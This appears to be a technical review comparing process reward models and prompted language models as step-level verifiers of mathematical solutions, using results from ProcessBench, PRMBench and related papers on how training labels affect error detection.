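This happens because harder problems need longer solutions, with more places to go wrong, and an olympiad answer is often a small whole number that a model can guess from a few cases. The annotators also counted a missing justification as an error, so some of the 259 solutions may have a gap in the argument but no false statement. Zheng and colleagues did not record error types, so we don't know how many do. The 51.8% is also a combined figure for several open models from 2024, calculated after the discards, and shouldn't be read as the rate for any one model.

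Checking only the final answer would let through 259 of the 759 flawed solutions on Omni-MATH, about a third, compared with 7 of 207 on GSM8K.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested PRMs on these 521 cases. Their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the error in about 66% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so in about 56%. The paper reports a lower average for the larger model, 58.1%, because it gives the seven GSM8K cases the same total weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Every other PRM averaged below 40%.

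One PRM found fewer than 4% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. It was trained on labels that mark a step correct if a model can continue from it to the right answer, so wrong steps in these solutions are often labeled correct. The 72-billion-parameter PRM does not seem to have this weakness. It located 64.5% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, almost the same as its 64.8% for all flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

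### The 2024 results

The table gives balanced F1 for some of the verifiers that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, ordered from highest to lowest average.

| Verifier | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
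| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | PRM | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The five existing PRMs averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained a sixth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, on the human step labels in PRM800K, and it scored 56.5. GPT-4o, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini all scored higher with no training for the task. These results show that dedicated verifiers are not always more reliable than general-purpose models.

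The results don't show that prompted general models beat trained verifiers either, because small prompted models did terribly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct 6.7, which is worse than blind guessing can achieve on solutions of this length. The two models failed in opposite ways. On GSM8K, the Llama model accepted only 6.2% of the sound solutions, while the Qwen model accepted all of them but located the error in just 7.7% of the flawed ones.

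The models compared also differed in size. The PRMs had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, QwQ-32B-Preview has 32 billion, and OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Training did help when the underlying model was the same, since the model behind the sixth PRM scored only 19.9 when prompted. A poorly chosen cut-off does not explain the low PRM scores, because even with the best cut-off for each problem set, Skywork-PRM-7B would have scored only 27.1 on OlympiadBench.

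QwQ's 71.5 comes from voting, since Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times on every solution and took the most common answer. With one run, always choosing the most likely next word, QwQ averages only 49.1, below the PRM trained on human labels. That setting may be unfair to reasoning models, which can get stuck repeating themselves. GPT-4o and o1-mini had a single run each, so voting did not contribute to their lead.

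GPT-4o's lead over the same PRM is also less solid than the averages suggest, because the two make different mistakes:

| Verifier | OlympiadBench TPR | OlympiadBench TNR | Omni-MATH TPR | Omni-MATH TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 87.3 | 35.7 | 86.3 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.4 | 45.8 | 65.6 | 45.2 |
| o1-mini | 95.6 | 80.2 | 91.7 | 74.8 |

The PRM accepts too many flawed solutions, while GPT-4o catches more errors but rejects over a third of the sound solutions. Balanced F1 favours GPT-4o because its two rates are closer together, but balanced accuracy, averaged over the four sets, puts the PRM slightly ahead, at 65.7 to 63.4. GPT-4o's advantage over trained verifiers on ProcessBench therefore depends partly on the choice of metric. o1-mini leads on both metrics because it has the highest TPR and TNR throughout this comparison.

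### Scores since 2024

In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, from the Alibaba team that built ProcessBench, released the two PRMs mentioned above, which averaged 78.3 and 73.5. The smaller one, with only 7 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o and narrowly beats QwQ-32B-Preview's eight-vote result. These scores were a large improvement over those of PRMs from a few months earlier, mostly because of better training labels.

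Generative PRMs followed. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on only 23,000 examples, all based on MATH problems. When its verdicts were combined by vote over several runs, it outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model ten times its size. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) then describes verifiers trained to also read the rest of the solution, and their own verdicts on earlier steps, before judging a step. They read ahead because the model writing the solution sometimes tries a wrong idea, then notices and abandons it. A verifier that reads only up to the wrong idea will mark it as the first error.

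The next table gives the newer PRMs' balanced F1 without voting, along with two prompted models.

| Verifier | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | PRM | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | Generative PRM | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
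| GPRM-14B (2026) | Generative PRM | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Prompted | about 91 | about 89 | about 82 | – | – |

GPRM-14B, from November 2026, has a lower average score than the 72-billion-parameter PRM from January 2025, but it scores higher on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Its average is lower because of GSM8K, where it locates only 62.3% of the errors, compared with 72.5% on Omni-MATH. Both GPRM-14B and GenPRM-7B do worse on the grade-school problems in GSM8K than on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, which is strange.

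The table's TPR and TNR for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in *OPV* (2025) and the known numbers of sound and flawed solutions in each set. *OPV* reports results under three scoring rules, which differ only in how readily a flawed solution counts as caught. The table uses the strictest rule, on the assumption that it requires the verifier to identify the exact step where the error occurs. If the rule is more forgiving, the true scores are lower. Under this assumption, gpt-oss-120b scores higher than every PRM in the table on all three sets, and close to o1-mini.

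Small general models have also improved. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 52.2 in 2024. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), its successor Qwen3-14B averages 71.6, about four points below GPRM-14B. The smaller Qwen3-8B reaches 72.3 in the same paper with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs without changing its weights. A prompt tuned for one benchmark transferred poorly to another in that study, so prompted scores like these partly reflect the work put into the prompt.

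This evidence lacks a direct comparison between current frontier models and the newest PRMs on competition problems. The GPRM comparison still uses GPT-4o and o1-mini as its proprietary critics, two years after their release, and o1-mini still ranks first. Current frontier models would very likely score at least as well. On the logic and science problems in *LSR-Ben* (2026), prompted GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-flash mostly beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained only on mathematics.

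### Nine kinds of planted error

PRMBench, with its injected errors, allows a finer comparison. Song and colleagues sort its 6,216 items into nine categories along three dimensions:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning, where the solution loops back to something it has already used.
- Soundness covers false statements, steps that contradict each other, rules borrowed from a setting where they do not apply, and false statements made with great confidence.
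- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and traps, meaning statements altered slightly so that they still look right. It also includes a set of correct alternative solutions, which a verifier should leave alone.

The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random labelling gets 50.

| Verifier | Kind | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Overall |
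|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 81.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | Prompted | 66.2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| o1-mini (394 items) | Prompted | 64.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 54.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (394 items) | Prompted | 62.9 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 59.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 59.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 |
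| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.1 | 45.7 | 60.7 | 47.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that even trained PRMs lag behind leading general-purpose models, but their results support this only weakly. The best PRM scored 0.6 points below the best prompted model and above GPT-4o, and the study tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 of the items to save money. The results show more clearly that people outperform both kinds of verifier, scoring about 15 points above the best model.

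The best PRM falls behind on simplicity. It scores 50.4 on redundant steps, no better than random labelling, while Gemini-2.0-thinking scores 68.5. A redundant step is usually true, so a PRM trained to judge correctness has little basis for flagging it, whereas a general model can be prompted to flag repetition. For a verifier meant to catch false reasoning, soundness is more relevant, and there the 72-billion-parameter PRM has the highest score of any model in the table, though it is still about ten points behind people. Its biggest advantage is on confident false statements, where it scores 78.6 against 71.8 for Gemini and 72.3 for o1-mini. It is also better at spotting traps, at 71.2 against 65.7 and 64.8.

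Both kinds of verifier do badly when a necessary condition is missing. The PRM and Gemini both score 60.3 on these items, DeepSeek-R1 scores 63.3, and people score 81.6. The text may contain no false sentence, so the verifier has to notice that the condition is missing.

The sensitivity averages hide how many wrong steps a verifier accepts. They include the correct alternative solutions, on which a verifier gets full marks by accepting every step, and most of the models score above 95 there. Several of the weaker PRMs accept most steps, right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepts 95.5% of the correct steps but catches only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Gemini-2.0-thinking, which has the joint highest overall score, also leans toward accepting steps. It accepts 89.0% of the correct steps and catches 49.8% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o catches more of the wrong steps (58.2%) but accepts fewer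 of the correct ones (82.9%).

The best PRMBench result in the newer work belongs to a trained verifier. GPRM-14B scores 74.6 overall, and its largest gain over GenPRM-7B is on redundant steps, where it scores 69.5 against 53.0. The weakness of earlier PRMs on simplicity was therefore something that training could fix. It even does a little better than older models on missing conditions, at 65.9. However, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compare it only with prompted models from 2024. (They also list Gemini-2.0-thinking at 70.3, where Song and colleagues report 68.8.)

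### How much the two benchmarks can still measure

Very high scores on ProcessBench are hard to interpret because some of the labeled error locations may be wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, especially for olympiad problems, and their agreement figures give a rough idea of how often experts differ. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, 47.8% got matching labels from the first three annotators, 25.6% needed a fourth annotator and 26.6% needed a fifth. In the last group, two of the five experts disagreed with the final label. Averaged over all these solutions, an individual expert agreed with the final label about 83% of the time.

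The first row below gives the result of the same calculation for each problem set. The other rows show how often two of the verifiers located the error.

| Flawed solutions, share matching the label (%) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator, with reference solution | 90 | 87 | 85 | 83 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 64.8 |

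The first row overstates the annotators' scores, because each annotator helped decide the labels and the most disputed solutions were removed. Even so, o1-mini came within one to eight points of those scores in 2024 without seeing a reference solution. A new model that scores a few points above o1-mini may be finding more errors, or it may just judge steps more like these particular annotators do. The gap between o1-mini and the best PRM is too wide to be explained by such differences in judgment.

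The OPV figures suggest that much of the remaining difficulty is in naming the same step as the annotators. gpt-oss-120b catches about 80% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions under the strictest scoring rule and over 99% under the most lenient one. If the lenient rule gives credit for any flag on a flawed solution, the model almost never accepts a bad solution in this set. It also rejects about 15% of the sound ones, which would be worth having experts recheck because some may contain errors the annotators missed.

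Contamination is a second worry, and *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) excludes ProcessBench from its experiments partly for this reason. It describes two of the benchmark's four problem sets as effectively saturated and notes that all four have been public for years, so a verifier may have memorised a problem and its standard solution. The worry is reasonable, but a memorised answer only helps the verifier detect that something is wrong. To score, it must still find the faulty step in a solution written by another model. Memorised ProcessBench labels would be a more serious problem. The labels have been public since the end of 2024, but o1-mini was released before then, so at least its score is unaffected.

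The overlap is easier to trace for PRMBench. Song and colleagues started from correct solutions in both the training and test portions of PRM800K, which many PRMs use as training data. Zheng and colleagues removed problems shared with ProcessBench before training their own PRM, but overlap with PRMBench has to be checked separately. The overlap does not seem to have helped much so far. Zheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on PRM800K, scores 58.3 on PRMBench, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has the same base model but learned from automatic labels, scores 65.5.

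Similarity in the style of errors may matter more. In its first stage, GPRM trains on solutions with injected errors, much like those in PRMBench. The 4-billion-parameter version already scored 72.9 on PRMBench after this stage, before training on its PRM800K examples. Some of its lead may therefore come from training on injected errors, which would help less with natural ones. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, the same version scored 72.3, slightly below GenPRM-7B.

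PRMBench has noisier labels than ProcessBench. Close to a tenth of its modifications may be faulty, and people score only 83.8, so a difference of a point or two between verifiers means very little. The 15-point gap between people and the models of early 2025 is too large for faulty items alone to explain, since both were tested on the same items.

Neither benchmark predicts how well a verifier will choose among finished solutions. Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions and found almost no correlation between the PRMs' ranking on this task and their ranking on PRMBench (−0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). The seven were within 2.4 points of each other at picking solutions, so their order on that task may be mostly noise. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained PRMs on different labels. The PRM that was best at picking solutions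 scored 40.1 on ProcessBench, while the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 despite being second worst at picking.

Some researchers also use ProcessBench to judge the steps after the first error, although it has no labels for those steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts them all as incorrect when examining its verifier's scores. Pandit and colleagues note that most of the benchmark's problems are not open-ended.

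ProcessBench can still separate weak verifiers from good ones, and it is a fair test of small models, which still perform well below the annotators. It is much less useful for ranking the best verifiers, because its solutions are short and were written by models far weaker than today's. Wang and colleagues count an average of about 760 tokens (word pieces) per solution, even in the olympiad sets.

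## What does training a dedicated verifier add when the underlying model is the same?

For an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, training on good labels adds roughly 30 to 55 points of balanced F1 on ProcessBench, compared with prompting the same model. For a model that already reasons at length before it answers, the gain is closer to 15 points. Many published comparisons can't isolate this gain because they compare a small process reward model with a large model such as o1-mini, so the two also differ in size and reasoning ability. In a fair test, researchers prompt one copy of a model, train another copy, and give both the same solutions.

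The clearest case is the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. It scores 56.5, while its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is built to solve mathematics problems, scores only 19.9 when prompted, even with eight votes per solution. To train the PRM, they replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that outputs "correct" or "wrong" at the end of each step, and they counted PRM800K's neutral steps as correct.

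| Problem set | TNR, prompted | TNR, trained | TPR, prompted | TPR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.5 | 53.1 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| MATH | 14.8 | 48.0 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.7 | 35.7 | 91.7 | 87.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 6.9 | 29.8 | 88.0 | 86.3 |

The prompted copy of the model accepts nearly everything. Training makes it three to five times as likely to locate an error but lowers its true positive rate by two to seven points. The trained copy also beats the prompted 72-billion-parameter model from the same series, which scores 45.5.

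Some of the 37-point gain comes from the mathematics model's unusually low score before verifier training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scores 32.6 when prompted, so the mathematics model may just be bad at following an instruction to judge a solution instead of writing one.

### Human labels and Monte Carlo labels

Khalifa and colleagues count about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions in PRM800K. Collecting that many labels from people is expensive, so most teams use labels that a computer can produce.

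The best-known method comes from Math-Shepherd, a 2024 project that labelled steps without human annotators. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. It then counts how many of these continuations reach the known right answer. Researchers call the result a Monte Carlo label, because it estimates a probability by random sampling. There are two versions:

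- Soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (all continuations)
- Hard label = "correct" if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise "wrong"

Take the cosine solution from earlier, in which step 2 contains the error and the right answer is 152. With eight continuations from each step, the counts might look like this (they are invented):

| Solution cut off after | Continuations that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
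|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Step 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

The hard labels put the first error at step 3, but the error is in step 2, which makes a false symmetry claim. One continuation from step 2 corrected the claim, since cos 208° is negative while cos(−28°) is positive, and solved the problem, so step 2 was labeled correct. A lucky guess would have had the same effect, and guessing is easier when the answer is a small whole number.

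Zhang and colleagues tried making the rule stricter, with cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8, and found that the resulting PRMs got worse as the cut-off rose. This is probably because a stricter rule marks more correct steps as wrong when the model finishing the solution is too weak to reach the answer.

A hard label marks a step correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. More sampling can't fix these labels, because it makes correct steps less likely to be marked wrong but wrong steps more likely to be marked correct. Suppose the model recovers from a certain wrong step 5% of the time and reaches the answer from a correct step in a hard problem only 10% of the time. With eight continuations, the chance of marking the wrong step correct is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and the chance of marking the correct step wrong is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With 32 continuations, the first chance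 rises to about 81% and the second falls to about 3%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute both mistakes to the same cause. A PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, but a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from that step, and that chance depends on the model that writes the continuations.

### How noisy Monte Carlo labels are

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels on the PRM800K test set, using seven Qwen models to write the continuations. Accuracy against the human labels ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, where random guessing would get 50%. Using a stronger model didn't help much; the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%.

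They also give two examples of how a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores steps. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM gives this step 88.9 out of 100, which would make sense if many continuations in its training data later caught errors of this kind. In another solution, the same PRM gives only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

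Xie and colleagues reduce label noise in two stages. In the first, a small language model checks whether each continuation that reached the correct answer did so by correcting the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure. This raised label accuracy by one to seven percentage points, but only to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

In the second stage, they train a PRM on these labels and let it rescore its own training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. (These are the published averages. The paper's own TPR and TNR figures imply averages up to three points higher.) The size of the improvement is a little surprising, because letting a model correct its own labels could easily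 entrench its mistakes. The final PRM still rejects 38% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 14% for the PRM trained on human labels.

### Labels from a judge or from the final answer

A larger language model can also label the steps by reading them. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. This avoids the problem of repaired steps, since the judge doesn't continue the solution, but any errors it misses are also missing from the labels. They then kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the solutions.

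The approach that needs the least labelling uses only the final answer. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) start from the rule that a solution is wrong if at least one of its steps is wrong. At each step, their PRM outputs the probability that an error has occurred by that point. A weighted average of these probabilities serves as the prediction for the whole solution, and training moves that prediction towards the known outcome.

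Jia and colleagues weight each step's error probability p by e^p, which favours the steps that look worst. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted average is about 0.66, compared with a plain average of about 0.53. Taking the maximum, 0.9, would follow the rule exactly, but when they tried this, the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where it has read the entire solution and can predict the outcome without locating any error.

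All of these methods have been used on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so their ProcessBench scores can be set side by side.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (prompted, eight votes) | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
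| Final answers only | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Judging model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Judge and Monte Carlo agree (released PRM) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

Training on poor labels can be worse than no training. After training on the Math-Shepherd data, the model does slightly worse on the two olympiad sets than it did when only prompted. The Qwen team's larger Monte Carlo set helps a lot on GSM8K, where it beats human labels, probably because continuations from a correct step nearly always succeed on easy problems. On Omni-MATH, however, the PRM trained on this set locates only 12% of the errors and rejects 46% of the sound solutions.

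The human labels cover only MATH problems and are the smallest of the four sets Zhang and colleagues compared, with about 264,000 samples against 860,000 for the judge. They still transfer best of the four to olympiad problems, so label quality mattered more than quantity in this comparison.

The released PRM in the last row, trained on filtered labels, scores 17 points more than the one trained on human labels. It also beats the judge, which gets 61.2 when prompted with eight votes. The PRM can outperform the judge that helped label its data because the Monte Carlo labels draw on the right answers, which the judge did not have. Monte Carlo estimation and the judge also tend to fail for different reasons, so an error location on which they agree is more likely to be right. The released PRM also had more training data, so filtering may not account for the whole gain.

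Training on final answers alone matches training on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels without sampling any continuations, so its score is better than it looks. However, Jia and colleagues chose one setting by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which slightly favours their method there. They acknowledge that their method still scores lower than training on human step labels.

Much of that gap may come from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the method treats as sound. In a separate experiment with another base model, Qwen3-4B, Jia and colleagues reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, "wrong" if any step was wrong. A PRM trained on these solution labels nearly matched one trained on all the step labels.

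### GenPRM and the value of writing before judging

The verifiers discussed so far give a score without any explanation. *GenPRM* tests a verifier that writes out its reasoning and runs code before it judges. For each step, the trained model writes an analysis and then a short Python program to check the step. The program runs, and the model receives the output before answering Yes or No.

The training examples start from Monte Carlo counts, but the labels depend on how much each step changes the chance of success:

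- Relative progress = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before it)

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. In the cosine example, step 1 lowers the rate from 0.875 to 0.75, a ratio of 0.86, so it passes. Step 2 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.125, a ratio of 0.17, so it fails and is now correctly identified as the error. The ProcessBench score rose modestly, from 73.2 with ordinary hard labels to 75.2. A cut-off of 1.0 gave only 72.3, presumably because random variation in the counts then causes many harmless steps to be marked wrong.

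QwQ-32B wrote the example analyses and programs. The researchers discarded any solution on which a judging model disagreed with the labels, which removed about half. They then trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter verifier to find out which part of the procedure matters. *GenPRM* reports these scores with eight runs per solution:

| What the verifier writes before judging a step | Balanced F1 |
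|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Reasoning in words | 78.8 |
| Reasoning, then code with its output | 80.5 |

Reasoning in words accounts for nearly all the gain. Code helps a lot on its own, but adds less than two points once the verifier also reasons in words. Perhaps a short program catches mostly calculation errors, which a careful written check also finds.

### ThinkPRM and what fine-tuning repairs

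A small amount of training can make a reasoning model a much better verifier. Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on only 1,000 written checks, covering about 8,000 step labels. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept a check only if it followed the required format, stayed under a length limit and agreed with the human label on every step. Fine-tuning the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters, took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

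The failures of the prompted models suggest that training on 1,000 examples mainly teaches a model how to carry out the verification task, since it seems unlikely to teach much mathematics. Some prompted models solved the problem from scratch and never judged the given solution. Others repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or gave a verdict in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Rewording the instruction slightly could change the score by three or four points.

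Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while its inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000, probably because they hit the token limit. After training, its checks were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained over 70 points of F1, so its score before training must have been very low. This suggests that its main problem was unusable output rather than poor judgment.

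ThinkPRM beats the prompted version of the same model by 7.2 points on part of ProcessBench when both are given the same number of tokens, which is a more telling comparison. It also beats a scoring PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels, by up to 8 points. So when the base model can already reason, training on a thousand good examples of checking works better than training on a hundred times as many bare labels.

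### DeepCritic and the trouble with rewarding the verdict

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that does not reason at length, to write long critiques. To produce the training data, a 72-billion-parameter model first critiqued each step of a PRM800K solution. It then critiqued the step again from a different angle, or looked for flaws in its first critique, and merged the two critiques. The second look was useful, since the first critique had missed the error in 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps in the final training set.

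Fine-tuning on 4,500 of these critiques raised the model's mean score over six test sets from 34.1 to 54.1, about level with the larger model that wrote them (54.6). Reinforcement learning on about 40,000 human-labelled solutions, with a reward of 1 for naming the right location and 0 otherwise, then raised the score to 67.1. With 14,000 automatically labelled solutions instead, it reached 63.5, so human labels helped but were not essential.

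Neither the filter nor the reward checks whether the reasoning in a critique is sound. The example Yang and colleagues use to showcase their critic illustrates the problem. The task is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution uses x for the first integer, so 4x + 12 = y², and includes the step that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model accepts this step. The trained critic marks it wrong, after several paragraphs arguing that y only has to be even.

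But the solution's claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The smallest case is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where y = 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. An annotator could still fault the step for lacking a proper justification, so the critic's verdict may well match the label. But the critic's stated reason is wrong and would mislead anyone who relied on the written critique.

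### Training with no labels at all

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, went further and used neither step labels nor final answers. They place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to each sign. The score for "the first error is at step 2" is then the product of the probabilities for plus, plus, minus. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is about 0.49. (They add logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

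One method scores many solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a copy of the model to choose the error locations with the highest joint score. Giving every solution in the batch the same label also produced a high score, so the method needed a correction for this shortcut.

| Verifier, all based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
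|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that only scores plus and minus signs | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Prompted critic that writes a review, eight votes | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |

The unsupervised PRM beats the judge from the same paper on every set, by 8.5 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on Omni-MATH, but that judge writes nothing before it answers. In the last row, Zheng and colleagues let the same model write a review first, and it scores higher than the PRM on all four sets. Voting doesn't explain the higher scores, since a single run of this prompted critic still averages 50.5.

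An ordinary prompt therefore gives the best verifier for this base model. The PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues is still useful, because it comes within a few points of a written review in a single pass over the solution and required no human labeling.

### What the training costs and where the gain shrinks

The next table compiles these results as ProcessBench averages. The scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B come from two papers that used different prompts, so the gain in that row is approximate.

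| Base model | Prompted | Trained | Change | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 73.5 | +53.6 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.7 | 66.3 | +33.6 | DeepCritic |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 78.3 | +32.8 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | 48.4 | −3.8 | Unsupervised PRM |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 75.2 | +13.9 | GenPRM-7B, one run |

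Excluding the unsupervised PRM, training a dedicated verifier adds the least for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only base model that already reasons at length. Without special training in verification, the prompted model scores higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct does after training on PRM800K (56.5). At this size, general training in reasoning improved error finding about as much as several hundred thousand human step labels did.

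R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also comes close to DeepCritic. Over the six test sets, Yang and colleagues report scores of 67.1 for DeepCritic and 63.4 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with one run each. With eight votes, the scores are 70.5 and 69.9, so the extra computation narrows the gap from 3.7 points to 0.6.

Preparing the data usually takes more work than the training itself. The Monte Carlo set that Xie and colleagues built has about a million steps, so generating eight continuations for each would produce about eight million partial solutions. Training the unsupervised PRM took only about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised one with the same design.

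A PRM trained on automatically generated labels is also liable to transfer poorly. The Qwen team's Monte Carlo PRM falls from 74.0 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K to 19.8 on the hardest olympiad set, a drop that testing on GSM8K alone would not reveal. Verifiers that write out their reasoning seem to transfer better. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, yet it chose better answers than the scoring PRM on samples of science questions (by 8 points) and programming tasks (by 4.5).

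The strongest case for a trained scoring PRM is that it needs less compute per judgment. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B processes a solution once and scores 73.5. GenPRM-7B writes an analysis and a program for every step, but scores only 75.2 with one run and needs eight runs to reach 80.5. For someone who has to check millions of solutions, the scoring PRM is the sensible choice, provided the solutions resemble its training data.

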